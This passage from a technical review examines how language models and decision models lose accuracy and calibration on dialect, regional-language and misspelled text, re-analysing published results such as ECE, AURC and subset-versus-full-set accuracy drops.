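Accuracy fell most on the planning problems, but much of the difference from the other categories comes from GPT-4o. The average on planning problems fell from 30.2% to 21.2%, a loss of 9 points or 30% of the SAE score, while the other three categories lost between 5.8 and 6.9 points. GPT-4o fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, and without it the average loss on planning problems would be 5.8 points, no worse than in the other categories. Nine of the 13 models solved fewer than 22% of these problems even in SAE, so they had little accuracy to lose. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, it scored 76.2% in SAE and 66.2% in AAE,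 which reduced the gap from 47 points to 10.

Over all the questions, step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's gap from 11.6 points to 4.3 but widened GPT-4's from 6.7 to 11.5. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did best, with 89.2% in SAE and 86.6% in AAE. It still gave about a quarter more wrong answers to the AAE versions.

Having the model reword the question in standard English before answering generally raised accuracy on the AAE questions, but not to the level the models reached on the SAE questions without rewording. It also generally raised accuracy on the SAE questions, which had no dialect to remove, so part of the gain probably came from the extra step. Rewording also made the models write more text, which costs more. And if a model misreads the AAE sentence, it will carry the error into the standard version. GPT-4o, for instance, treated "you gon'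 write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and missed the instruction to give the function that name. A function with any other name would fail the automatic tests even if its logic were correct.

Lin and colleagues also ran Multi-VALUE on their SAE questions. Accuracy generally fell further as the tool inserted more AAE features, but for four of the five models, even the heaviest rewriting lowered accuracy much less than the human rewrites did. The researchers attribute this difference to phrases that no grammar rule covers, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". Rule-based tests may therefore understate how much accuracy AAE speakers lose. However, the chattier tone of the human rewrites may also have contributed, and separating the two effects would require an equally chatty SAE version.

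### A headline of "up to 20%"

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE on a much larger scale. They rewrote the questions in three benchmarks into AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English, but left the answer options unchanged. The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU, and the models tested were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. In their abstract, they report accuracy losses of up to 20%, but across all questions, no model lost more than 5.6 points on any benchmark in any dialect. In AAE, GPT-4o mini lost 1.8 points on BoolQ, 0.7 on SciQ and 1.8 on MMLU.

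The larger figures cover only the questions that each model answered correctly in SAE. Its SAE score on those questions is 100% by definition, so its dialect score can only be the same or lower. On MMLU in Singaporean English, Gemma 2B scored 78.4% on those questions, a drop of 21.6 points. Across all questions, it scored 34.1% in both SAE and Singaporean English.

The published percentages and counts make it possible to work out how many answers changed in each direction, over the 11,612 MMLU questions that the Singaporean rules altered:

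| Model | Right in SAE | Right in SAE only | Right in dialect only | Drop on the subset | Drop on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 3,957 | about 860 | about 860 | 21.6 points | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7,118 | about 720 | about 390 | 10.1 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 8,303 | about 930 | about 600 | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

Gemma gained as many right answers as it lost. If the researchers had instead kept the questions it got right in Singaporean English, its accuracy would have been almost 22 points lower in SAE. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that could reliably answer 12% of them and guessed the rest would score 34%. Any rewording, in dialect or not, can change these lucky guesses.

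GPT-4o mini's loss is smaller but more convincing, because the model lost about 330 more correct answers than it gained. Pan and colleagues defend the subset as a way to find questions that a model can answer in SAE but not in a dialect, and a Singaporean user would have received those 930 wrong answers. Average confidence, however, should fall only by the net loss of 2.8 points. Confidence should already have been low on many of the questions whose answers changed, whichever dialect the user asked them in.

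On the 6,772 MMLU questions that the Chicano English rules altered, GPT-4o mini's accuracy falls by 1.1 points, from 66.5% in SAE to 65.4% in the dialect. One comparison shows a loss of 6.1 points because it uses the model's SAE accuracy on the full set, 71.5%, as the baseline. That overstates the effect of dialect, since the altered questions were harder than the full set even in SAE.

Three grammar features, existential "it", a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all", each account on their own for at least 45% of the loss in several dialects, and for 64–85% in AAE, Appalachian and Southern English. These shares cover only questions that contain the feature and that the model got right in SAE. For example, when "Which fraction is greater than 2 over 5?" became "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?", GPT-4o mini changed its answer from 5 over 10 to 4 over 10, which is equal to 2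 over 5, not greater. Existential "it" lowers accuracy by 3.1 points where it applies, but it applies to only 1,629 of roughly 32,700 questions, so it lowers the overall score by only about 0.16 points. Because the loss is so concentrated, a developer could lower confidence on those questions alone.

### AAE and West African Pidgin English

Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain’t Right*, compared AAE with West African Pidgin English, which an estimated 140 million people speak and which many linguists class as a language in its own right. They took 100 factual questions from a reading test, removed the passages that contained the answers, and rewrote the questions with an online AAE converter and a Pidgin translation program. A speaker of the dialects reviewed the results. One question in Pidgin begins "Along wit drought, wetin na one other factor". Human raters then judged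 the answers, with these error rates:

| Model | SAE | AAE | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

None of the AAE differences is statistically significant, while the Pidgin differences are significant for GPT-4o mini and Grok 2. There could still be a gap in AAE, because a hundred questions are too few to detect even a three-point loss, and in the much larger tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini lost no more than about two points in AAE. The significance tests for Pidgin are rough because they assume each model's SAE error rate is known exactly and don't account for the questions being paired. Error rates are high even in SAE, partly because some of the reference answers were out of date.

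Coggins and colleagues report that when the models did not understand a question, they rarely indicated this and tried to answer anyway. In a question about NASA, one model mistook the West African interjection "Chai" for a scientist's name. A user would have had no hint from the answer that the model had misread the question.

### Do models treat dialect as noise?

AAE might lower accuracy simply because it is unfamiliar to the model, as text full of typing errors would be. If so, a developer could set confidence using perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity averaged 9.4 on ReDial's SAE questions and 17.5 on the AAE versions.

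Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding errors to the SAE questions until their perplexity passed that of the AAE versions. The two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on AAE than on error-filled SAE of similar perplexity. If that holds for other models, a warning based only on how strange the text looks would understate the risk of error for AAE speakers.

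Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used a similar comparison to test for prejudice. They showed ten models the same passage in standard German and in one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian, and presented the two versions as the work of different writers. The models had to assign adjectives such as "educated" or "sloppy" to one writer or the other. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for seeing dialect writers as uneducated, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype.

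The researchers then replaced the dialect passage with standard German with about half the words randomly altered. The models showed less bias against the writer of the garbled text than against the dialect writer on every trait except friendliness. The difference was significant in all models for carelessness and rural background, and in most models for the other traits. This shows that models respond to dialect differently from random errors and associate it with a kind of person. The experiment measured prejudice, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model answers a question in Bavarian correctly.

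### The gap in recent models

Small open models can still lose a lot of accuracy when text is in dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on VALUE, its African American English (AAE) counterpart. Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% on GLUE and 56.1% on VALUE, and the other two models scored about ten points lower on VALUE than on GLUE.

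The researchers then trained the models on text from 18 varieties of English and on ordinary instructions. Qwen3-8B's AAE score rose to 65.6%, but its SAE score fell to 64.0%, so part of the gap closed because SAE speakers got worse answers. Gemma-3-4B's gap narrowed from 10.0 points to 7.1, which a developer who tracked only the gap would count as progress, but its accuracy fell by 12.0 points in SAE and 9.1 in AAE.

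In Vietnamese, the loss varied by dialect and model. Tran and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points across ten models. It fell most, by 6.2 and 4.7 points, in two dialect groups from the north-central region, and rose slightly in the northern dialect, which is closest to the written standard. GPT-4o, the strongest of the ten models, lost about one point on average. But it lost 11.6 points on ReDial, where people also rewrote the questions, so human rewriting alone doesn't explain the large losses there.

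Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, provide some of the newest evidence. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 400 questions about people's email archives, along with the emails that a search had retrieved for each. They also tested it as an agent that carries out office tasks with software tools, on benchmarks called ToolTalk and WorkBench. Multi-VALUE inserted every dialect feature wherever it would fit, which the researchers call a deliberate worst case. The table gives the success rate with the original wording and the change in points for each dialect:

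| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

All four losses on the email questions are statistically significant, but on the agent tasks only the Singaporean losses and the ToolTalk loss in Indian English are. Chen and colleagues also ran a control on the email questions that Pan and colleagues' study lacked. They reworded the questions in plain standard English, and accuracy changed by half a point at most. The model got only 7.2% of the original questions wrong, so a loss of 2.6 to 3.9 points means 36% to 54% more wrong answers on the dialect versions.

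Ungrammatical English that followed no dialect's rules lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on the email questions, less than any of the dialects did, but by 9.3 points on ToolTalk, more than three of the dialects did. This only weakly supports the idea that dialect lowers accuracy more than plain errors do.

Greater overall ability did not make models more robust to dialect here. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate of three models on the original wording, but its accuracy fell significantly in six of eight dialect comparisons, compared with four for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so even these figures describe an earlier generation.

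The loss is only a few points, even though leading models often can't tell which dialect they are reading. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify the dialect of a conversation and to pick the reply that suited it. The best, including Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 70%, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. The researchers suggest that such mistakes lead to wrong answers. If a British customer orders "red pants" and the shopping agent takes the customer for an American, it will buy trousers instead of underwear. But they did not test how often this happens, and most questions don't depend on such a word. Recognizing a dialect doesn't guarantee a suitable reply either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), recent models could detect features of the dialect when asked to, but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream English. Neither result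 measures how often an answer is right.

The reliability of warnings depends as much on the kind of mistake as on the number. Chen and colleagues examined 118 cases in which GPT-5.6 Terra had the right email in front of it and still answered wrongly. Misreading the request, rather than declining to answer, distinguished the mistakes caused by rewording from the others. When the search had failed to find the right email, the model gave a confident answer far more often than it reported that the information was missing.

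## Measured calibration on dialect and regional-language text

A model that misreads a dialect question might still report low confidence in its answer. Checking this requires measuring both confidence and accuracy for the same answers on dialect text, which very few researchers have done. Two teams did something close to this in autumn 2026. Both tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability with every answer, and both predicted that its calibration would be worse on dialect or regional-language text. Neither prediction came true. But Jev works differently from a chatbot, and the chat models one team also tested were far less well calibrated.

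### What a decision model does

Jev is a decision model, which means it picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. A shop could use one to sort customers' messages into "care instructions", "sizes" and "delivery", and pass a message to staff whenever the model's confidence is low.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of question Jev accepts. A "choice" question has up to 255 options, and Jev returns a probability for each. For a "score" question, Jev places a text on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels. A "noul" question has a yes-or-no answer, and Jev returns the probability of yes.

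For choices and scores, Jev also returns a single confidence figure, which differs from the probability of the option it chose. With K options and a top probability of p, the formula in Jev's documentation is

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence score is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it gives a single option a probability of 100%. With 23 options, a probability of 75% becomes a confidence of 74%, but with two options it becomes 50%. A developer who took that 50% to mean an even chance of error would send many correct answers for checking.

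TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. It calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the details. An earlier published method rewards a model for accurate probabilities, using a score similar to the Brier score. Much of a chatbot's training rewards the answers people prefer, which does less to encourage accurate probabilities.

### Recognizing features of Indian English

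Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared Jev with 19 chat models on 18 labelling tasks, such as spotting misinformation or figurative language. One task was to identify which of 23 dialect features appears in a piece of Indian English. They used Jev's own confidence figure, but asked the chat models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 because none of the services they used returned usable token probabilities.

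Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063 on the Indian English dialect task, lower than the median of 0.157 on the seven other tasks that involve labelling short texts. The researchers had expected Jev to be worse calibrated on dialect, because its training on commercial decisions probably included little of it.

Jev's confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Jev got 71% of the 266 items right. It got 92% right on the 77 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, and 62% right on the rest.

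With so few items, an ECE of 0.063 is about as low as the test could show. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.07 by chance if its answers were spread evenly over the 15 bins. Ibrahim and Zaki's 95% interval for Jev runs from 0.060 to 0.131, so a moderate calibration error is also possible.

A model can also have a low ECE when nearly all its answers are wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki later ran 11 open decision models on the same tasks. One of them, Verdict, got only 5 of the 266 dialect items right, but its ECE was 0.086, not much higher than Jev's. Its average confidence can't have been above about 10%, so it usually gave its wrong answers low confidence.

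Jev's good calibration on dialect is weak evidence of its calibration on other tasks. When rating the empathy in messages from a peer-support forum, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got only 38% of those right, barely better than guessing among the three possible labels. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small labelled sample for each new task before relying on it.

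### How chat models did on the same task

Among the 22 models in the main comparison, the next lowest ECE on the dialect task was 0.181. It belongs to a very small open decision model that got 14% of the items right. The best chat model was Claude Sonnet 5, with an ECE of 0.265. The table compares Jev and some of the chat models with their own median over the study's 15 main tasks:

| Model | Accuracy on the dialect task | ECE on the dialect task | Median ECE over 15 tasks |
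|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 71% | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 0.265 | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45% | 0.272 | 0.066 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37% | 0.280 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 0.291 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43% | 0.382 | 0.216 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 0.425 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 0.435 | 0.233 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 0.712 | 0.271 |

All 19 chat models had a higher ECE on the dialect task than their own median. The three Claude models in the table were the best calibrated overall, better than Jev, but their calibration error on dialect was about four times their usual level. The prediction that failed for Jev therefore roughly holds for the chat models, although Ibrahim and Zaki registered it only for Jev and for a slightly different set of comparison tasks.

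In some cases the models were clearly overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was right 23% of the time, with an ECE of 0.712. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 94%. Even Opus 5's confidence carried little information. Its Brier score was 0.226, only slightly better than the 0.247 it would have got by giving its actual accuracy, 45%, as its confidence in every answer.

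None of this shows that Indian English caused the poor calibration. The task has no Standard American English (SAE) version, so the comparison is with other tasks rather than with the same questions in SAE. It also has more answer options than any other task except one, in which the model reads about a film character and chooses among 114 character types. That task doesn't involve dialect, but Opus 5's ECE was even higher on it, at 0.367, and Sonnet 5's was 0.496. Jev's was 0.126, although it got only 25% of the items right. Chat models may simply overstate their confidence when they have many similar options to choose from.

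The labels may be another cause. A small untrained model got exactly the scores it would get by always choosing one label, which suggests that this label is correct for 44% of the dialect items. Always choosing it would match or beat most of the chat models on accuracy. On macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, the best chat model scored 59.8, close to Jev's 64.0. The chat models therefore seem to have struggled mainly with the most common label, and they may have disagreed with the annotators about when to use it.

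Naming a grammatical feature is also a different skill from answering a person who uses it. A model could easily tell a customer how to wash a jacket without being able to name the feature of Indian English in the question, or it might name the feature correctly and still misunderstand the question. Ibrahim and Zaki say that one task on one dialect can't establish that Jev is fair.

They also tried to correct each model's confidence with a single scaling factor fitted on three other tasks. This cut Llama 4 Scout's median ECE from 0.312 to 0.060 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.233 to 0.076, but Opus 5's rose slightly. They report only medians for this test, so it is unclear whether the correction would help on dialect.

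Models can also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar content. *MSQA* (2026) tested chat models on factual questions from different cultures. For most of the models, only 20% to 50% of the answers given with a stated confidence above 90% were right. ECE was 0.341 for GPT-5.2, 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next. The questions weren't about dialect, but people who write in a regional variety may well ask about local matters too.

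Newer models have replaced several of those in the table, and Jev now has a newer version, 1.14. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.045 for that version, but on tasks that involve images, so the result for version 1.13 is still the relevant one for dialect.

### Regional languages of Indonesia

In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on sentences in several of Indonesia's regional languages, including Javanese, Balinese and Buginese. These are separate languages, not dialects of Indonesian, so the results apply to dialect speakers only by analogy. But unlike the Indian English test, the study had the same sentences in both Indonesian and the regional languages. Native speakers had translated each sentence from Indonesian, so the regional versions were not about harder subjects.

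Jev had to label sentences as positive or negative, with "neutral" as a third option in one dataset, or identify which of five emotions they expressed. The researchers expected its ECE to be higher on the regional languages because *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) had found worse calibration in languages with little training text. They also expected a higher AURC, which means more errors among the answers that a system accepts.

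The table shows the score on the regional languages minus the score on Indonesian, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers are worse for speakers of the regional languages.

| Dataset | Regional languages | ECE | Overconfidence | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NusaX, sentiment | 10 | −0.036 (−0.054 to −0.018) | −0.040 | +0.058 (0.035 to 0.066) |
| NusaTranslation, sentiment | 7 | −0.020 (−0.037 to −0.010) | −0.023 | +0.039 (0.030 to 0.047) |
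| NusaTranslation, emotion | 7 | +0.010 (−0.013 to 0.024) | +0.017 | +0.090 (0.076 to 0.105) |

Calibration was slightly better on the regional languages in both sentiment datasets and about the same in the emotion dataset. Jev got more answers wrong in the regional languages, but its confidence fell by about as much as its accuracy.

NusaX has only 400 Indonesian test sentences against 4,000 in the regional languages, and ECE is biased upward on small samples, so Jev could look worse calibrated on Indonesian than it is. But overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, doesn't have this bias and fell by about the same amount as ECE. A bigger limitation is that each figure in the table pools all the regional languages in a dataset, which could hide overconfidence in Buginese, where Jev was least accurate.

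Fadli and colleagues ran the same sentences through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a chat model whose token probabilities they could obtain. It was about as accurate as Jev but consistently overconfident, and its ECE was 0.039 to 0.127 higher than Jev's. As with Indian English, the good calibration seen in Jev was not found in an ordinary chat model on the same text.

### How confidence can be right on average and catch fewer errors

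AURC was worse for the regional languages in all three datasets. This could happen even with good calibration, as an invented example shows. Suppose Jev labels 100 sentences in Indonesian and the same 100 in a regional language, and a staff member has time to check 20 answers in each language.

In Indonesian, Jev gives 80 answers a confidence of 95%, and 76 of them are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 60%, and 12 of them are right. In the regional language, it gives 80 answers a confidence of 80%, and 64 of them are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 65%, and 13 of them are right. Each confidence level equals the share of answers that are right, so ECE is 0 in both languages.

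The member of staff checks the 20 least confident answers in each language:

| | Indonesian | Regional language |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 88% | 77% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 77% |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 23 |
| Wrong answers among the 20 checked | 8 | 7 |
| Wrong answers among the 80 not checked | 4 | 16 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The same amount of checking catches two-thirds of the errors in Indonesian but less than a third in the regional language. Jev's confidence drops by the right amount on average in the regional language, but it drops on nearly all the answers instead of just the wrong ones. The two groups of answers, at 80% and 65%, are so close that checking the lower group is not much better than checking answers at random.

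Good calibration still protects regional speakers from most wrong answers if a company accepts only those with at least 90% confidence, because at least 90% of the accepted answers will be right in either language. In the example, however, 80 of the Indonesian answers would pass and none of the regional ones would. Regional speakers would wait for a human every time, even though Jev labelled 77 of their 100 sentences correctly.

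Fadli and colleagues interpret the higher AURC as a loss of Jev's ability to rank its errors. That probably explains part of the difference, but lower accuracy alone also raises AURC. They did not report AUROC, which would have separated the two effects. Either way, if a system accepts the same share of answers in the regional languages as in Indonesian, more of the accepted answers will be wrong in the regional languages.

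The most accurate chat models had better AURC scores than Jev. On a smaller set of NusaX sentences in all 12 languages, the stated confidence of the leading Claude and GPT models gave an AURC of 0.021 to 0.033, against 0.066 for Jev. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with a macro-F1 of 89.0 to Jev's 78.3. Part of the AURC difference comes from the chat models' higher accuracy, so it doesn't prove that their confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A system using these models could still accept the same share of answers with fewer errors, but the Claude models whose prices the study reports cost several hundred times as much as Jev.

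### What translation and extra labels changed

Jev did better on sentences that shared more words with the Indonesian version. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.15 to 1.52, depending on the dataset. A dialect usually shares far more vocabulary with its standard language than Buginese does with Indonesian, so the accuracy losses for dialect speakers may be nearer the low end of what this study found.

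Giving Jev the original Indonesian sentence instead raised its accuracy in every regional language. The gain was largest for Buginese, at 37.2 percentage points, and for Makassarese, at 34.1 points on emotions and 16.2 on sentiment. In Betawi, Javanese, Minangkabau and Sundanese, the gain on the larger sentiment dataset was about two points and not statistically significant. The AURC differences above also use the Indonesian version as their baseline, so they show how a perfect translation would affect Jev's confidence.

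Real translation software helped much less. When the researchers ran the regional sentences through NLLB, an open translation model, before giving them to Jev, accuracy fell in 6 of the 13 cases tested. The main exception was Buginese, where accuracy rose by 11.7 points even though NLLB's translations were worst for that language. Translation mostly added errors in languages Jev already handled well, though even a bad translation helped with those it handled poorly. A chatbot that rewrote every dialect question into the standard language before answering could therefore give worse answers to speakers whose dialect it already handled well.

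Fadli and colleagues also asked how many labelled sentences it would take to train a local model that matched Jev. With 500 labels per language, a simple word-counting classifier could not reliably match Jev in 9 of the 10 NusaX regional languages. Buginese was again the exception and needed only 25 labels. The standard was strict, because the low end of the classifier's 95% interval had to reach Jev's score. With 500 labels, the classifier's average score was higher than Jev's in four of the ten languages.

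The researchers used these labels to train a replacement for Jev, not to correct Jev's confidence. The study therefore doesn't show how many labelled sentences would restore Jev's ability to pick out errors, which the researchers list as a question for future work.

They still found a use for the uncorrected confidence scores. For the 30% of emotion decisions that Jev was least sure about, they used IndoBERT, a small Indonesian model they had trained on about 3,000 labelled sentences per language. This raised macro-F1 to 67.6, compared with 62.9 for Jev alone and 64.7 for IndoBERT alone. The two models made different mistakes, so the combination beat both even though Jev's confidence was only mediocre at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

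All of the sentences were translations, so they may be closer to Indonesian than what people write for themselves. They also had the translators' spelling, not that of a customer typing a complaint in a hurry. Sentiment and emotion are fairly easy to label, so the results may not carry over to factual questions such as the one about ethanol.

### Conflicting results from other languages

TypeSafe says that it tuned Jev mainly on English and that users should test it on other languages first. Fadli and colleagues cite an audit in which Jev's calibration error was three times as high in Russian as in English. Russian has far more text online than Buginese, so a lack of training text can't fully explain poor calibration outside English.

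Some of chat models' overconfidence may come from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became more overconfident in languages with little training text, even when the tuning data contained none of those languages and accuracy did not improve. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same happens with dialects, but if it does, tuning a chatbot on standard English could make its confidence less reliable for dialect speakers without changing its answers.

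Deußer and colleagues have collected data that could answer part of the question for Jev. They tested it on 37 datasets covering more than 200 language varieties. Jev was less accurate in languages with little training text, and so were two open chat models. They published all the models' responses, including the probabilities, so other researchers can calculate ECE and AUROC for each variety without running the models again.

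### African American English and Arabic dialects

No study appears to have compared numerical confidence with accuracy on questions in African American English (AAE) or in Arabic dialects. Recent studies of AAE and Arabic dialects measure accuracy or changes in the answer. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) reports accuracy on exam questions in five Arabic dialects and finds that many models did worse than chance at identifying the dialect. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared a prestigious Arabic dialect with a less prestigious one. Almost all models were more accurate in the prestigious dialect, though often only slightly, as Pan and colleagues had found for varieties of English.

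If a model's answer changes with the dialect, that can still limit how confident the model should be. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked six models to label the sentiment of the same social media posts in AAE and SAE. To rule out translation errors, the study also translated the SAE version back into AAE and looked at the posts where the model gave both AAE versions the same label. Even then, the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of the posts, depending on the model.

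If two versions of a post express the same sentiment but get different labels, at least one label is wrong. A model that changes its label on 48% of the posts is therefore wrong on at least 24% of the versions, so its accuracy is at most 76%. An average confidence of 90% would be at least 14 points too high. If the model changes its label on 13% of the posts, its accuracy is at most about 93%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so a developer could apply it to AAE text straight away. It can't show which dialect gets the wrong labels, or whether the model was less confident when it gave them.

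## Calibration under typing errors and across languages, and attempts to correct it

There are no calibration studies on AAE, so further evidence comes by analogy from text with typing errors and questions in other languages, which also differ from most of what a model saw in training. Ovadia and colleagues began this line of testing in 2019 and found that calibration tends to get worse as inputs differ more from the training data.

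Typing errors and other languages are only rough proxies for dialect. Unlike dialects, typing errors follow no grammar, and languages such as Yoruba and Bengali are much further from SAE than AAE is. A pattern that appears with both typing errors and other languages is more likely to hold for dialects than one that appears with only one of them.

### Typing errors and capital letters

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, an open decision model similar to Jev, on short texts such as customer-support messages. They altered the texts in six ways: typing errors at two rates, all capitals, lower case without punctuation, removal of the second half, and removal of the tone. Capitals did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising ECE, averaged over groups of questions with similar numbers of options, from 0.170 to 0.260.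 Capitals give the model different and usually rarer tokens, even though a person can read "MY ORDER NEVER ARRIVED" without trouble.

The pair then tried to correct the confidence scores by sorting the clean-text answers into bins by confidence and replacing each score with the share of right answers in its bin. On the capitalized text, this correction lowered ECE from 0.260 to 0.169. A correction fitted on the capitalized text itself lowered it to 0.116, so the clean-text version achieved 63% of the possible improvement. For Maya-v1, a fine-tuned version of Laya, it achieved only 38%. Maya-v1 was well calibrated on clean text, with an ECE of 0.056, but its ECE rose to 0.202 on capitalized text. A language model wrote and labelled all the texts, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

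Typing errors did less harm to calibration in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which covers several other decision models. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, with typos in 20% of the characters. The smallest model lost 10 points of accuracy and changed 17% of its answers, but its ECE rose by only 0.030 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.09). Its confidence probably fell along with its accuracy. Larger models changed 5% to 8% of their answers. Removing capitals and punctuation changed ECE by at most 0.05 in either direction.

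A modest rise in average error can still break a rule that depends on the most confident answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a test of Laya and Jev in which the system accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, set so that 95% of accepted answers are right. Thresholds chosen on clean text met that target on other clean text but not on text with typos. The paper also reports a search for the typos most harmful to Laya. A few were enough to reverse confident decisions, and Laya's confidence on the clean text did not predict which decisions were fragile. Ordinary writers don't choose their typos to cause errors, but someone who misspells every third word has many chances to make a damaging one.

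Tests that use random typos may overstate the effect of real misspellings. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) compares the two on 400 school maths problems, using LLaDA, a language model that fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. Misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.666 to 0.633, a drop about the size of the sampling error. Randomly swapped characters lowered it to 0.575, but they also damaged the problems themselves. The real misspellings left the numbers in the problems intact, and LLaDA still solved 76.5% of the problems, against 37% with swapped characters.

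Chat models make mistakes on misspelled questions too. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that both large and small models perform worse in several languages when typos follow the local keyboard layout. It is an open question whether their confidence falls along with their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If unfamiliar wording has the same effect as a harder task, people who write with many errors will see confidence that is too high. This may not hold, because those tasks were hard in content, and a model might detect strange spelling more readily than a gap in its knowledge.

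### Calibration and separation outside English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested open models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU questions that human translators had put into 14 other languages. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table gives the results for five families:

| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
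|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Separation was worse outside English in all eight model families, by 0.06 to 0.16. Calibration was worse in seven, and the exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in English as well. Results from the two Qwen models suggest that more multilingual training text improves calibration but not separation. Qwen2.5's training data covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119. Between the two, the calibration gap between English and other languages shrank from 0.055 to 0.016, while the separation gap went from 0.081 to 0.089. Jev's results on Indonesian regional languages are consistent with this, since calibration was good but there were more errors among the accepted answers.

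Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident in other languages. Someone using a language other than English would therefore see too few warnings from Aya and too many from LLaMA3.

LLaMA3's ECE of 0.231 may be too high, though. Its Brier score outside English averaged 0.230, about what a model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its accuracy in that language, which would mean no calibration error. An ECE of 0.231 would add at least 0.05 to that score. LLaMA3 could still have scored 0.230 only if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as in English, and its AUROC of 0.64 makes that unlikely. The drop in AUROC is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the ECE.

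LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English was 0.082, in Yoruba. It answered only 27% of the four-option Yoruba questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and its AUROC there was 0.58. The low ECE mostly reflects low confidence in wrong answers, as it did for the decision model Verdict on Indian English.

Zhou and colleagues also asked LLaMA3 to write free-form answers and state its confidence in them. On factual questions, the ECE of this stated confidence was 0.269 in English and averaged 0.411 in other languages. On maths word problems, it was 0.128 in English and averaged 0.238 in other languages.

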